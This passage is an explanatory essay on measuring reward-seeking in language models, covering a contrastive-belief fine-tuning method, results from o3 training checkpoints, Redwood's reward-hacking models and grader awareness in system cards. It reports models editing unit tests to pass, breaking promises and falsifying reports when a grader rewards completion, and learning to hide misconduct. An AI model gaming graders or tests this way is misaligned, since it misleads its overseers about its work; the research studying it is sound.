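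The reply to the argument from breadth is that the motive "do what the user asked" also helps with every kind of task. Other motives could earn high reward too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of them. Fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed model's behaviour, or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers want something that this influence would bring them. The third family is mixtures of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. A related essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that models that behave almost identically in training can act very differently once deployed. It also acknowledges that the underlying theory leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motives.

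Turner's argument shows that high reward doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker, though the opposing argument shows that it could. To find out whether a particular model became one, researchers need to change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking by fine-tuning models on invented documents. Reading a model's reasoning would have missed some cases. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because a model may recognise the test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised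 the test and chose the coding style that users preferred.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a feature with two harmless alternatives. In Python, for example, a program can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop.
2. Generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one alternative and another party, such as users, prefers the other. The documents describe these preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the model can't simply imitate an example.
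3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the feature.

The documents need a second party because a model may assume that everyone wants what the grader wants. In early experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it used comprehensions.

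A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

$$\text{grader gap}=p_{\text{grader}}-p_{\text{other}}$$

Here $p_{\text{grader}}$ is how often the feature appears in programs written by the copy whose documents say the grader prefers it, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is how often it appears in programs written by the copy whose documents say the other party prefers it. The following example uses invented rates to show how the gap distinguishes the three explanations.

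| What guides the model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when the preferences are reversed | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| What users want | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| What the grader rewards | 90% | 20% | +70 points |

A real model may respond to both parties, so the gap measures which has more influence. To average over features, Højmark and colleagues used the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Rises from 50% to 59% and from 90% to 99% are both 9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.4 and the second by 11.

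### The rise during o3's training

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 model that OpenAI released. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. Testing three coding-style features and both directions of preference required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

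Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main tests.

Later checkpoints might have learned the documents better. The small changes in the gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that weighted users and leadership equally would show no gap however well it had learned their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

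In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree. One rewards completing the task by any means, and the other demands honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
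|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the grader's preference roughly doubled the odds that the model broke a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The effect was also small early and large late in a second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports for a regulator.

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it much more willing to break promises. Most of the gap came from the sharp fall when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

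These results don't refute Turner's claim, which is about models that reliably choose reward over completing the task when they can't have both. The choice of coding style doesn't test this claim, because a model can complete the task in either style. The late checkpoint came closer to testing it when it gave up the task to keep its promise, which it believed the grader wanted, but it could have chosen honesty for other reasons. The study also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. It does show that a model's beliefs about its grader can outweigh its developers' stated wishes.

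### A check on known reward hackers

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit tests. The model based on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had an average grader gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2. This matched Redwood's impression that the first model had absorbed the training more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest a broader sensitivity to the grader. But comparing against unmodified models doesn't separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of reinforcement learning in general.

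Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weaker training and to the original model's preference for the grader. Changes between checkpoints are therefore more informative than the gap at a single checkpoint.

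A small gap is especially hard to interpret because a model may recall the documents when asked about them directly but not while programming. The o3 evidence also comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

The graders in the documents were fictional. The style documents described an automated OpenAI code grader used with verifiable rewards, and Redwood's models were trained on unit tests. The grader in such a study doesn't have to be a learned evaluator, so these results don't show whether training on a reward model produces more reward-seeking than training on a fixed check.

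### Grader awareness in system cards

The system cards that developers publish with new models offer more direct evidence about learned evaluators. They mostly report grader awareness, meaning that a model represents the fact that something will score its work. Awareness alone isn't reward-seeking, just as a student can know that an essay will be marked without writing only for the marker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a related behaviour, "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

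Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, examined coding environments used to train a different version of the model. The researchers used a network that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions, then checked the results with simpler probes because the descriptions can be wrong. Awareness of being graded was more common in environments where the model had more opportunity to exploit a model-based grader, and it increased in those environments during training. Most of this awareness was a passive expectation of being graded, but in some cases the model seemed to choose actions to satisfy the grader, nearly always without saying so.

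Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity associated with grader awareness. The model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its good conduct or said that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, which suggests that awareness had helped it write what the graders favoured. The changes were mainly in presentation, with no serious increase in misaligned behaviour observed. Anthropic did not test whether strengthening awareness would lead to more exploitation.

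Awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model, so habits that depend on awareness may weaken after training. But when researchers made training prompts look more like real use, those habits became less common even though awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must matter too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, counted only awareness that appeared in the model's written output. Most long agentic coding episodes showed it at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate rose little afterwards. In environments concerned with alignment and with helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic doesn't think the model was exploiting the grader in most of the cases it counted. The June and September results come from different models, environments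 and measurements, so they don't establish whether awareness normally grows during training.

### Training against reward-seeking

Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. A reward-seeker penalised for lying may learn that this grader penalises lies, but still be willing to lie where it expects a different grader or none. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. More generally, penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide them without removing the misconduct.

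A developer can measure the grader gap at several checkpoints, using the same documents each time, and inspect the rewards if the gap rises suddenly. It should first confirm that the model recalls the documents during the test tasks. It should also keep the measurement out of the reward, as Anthropic did with its probe scores for Mythos 5, because training on it would reward the model for appearing less reward-seeking.
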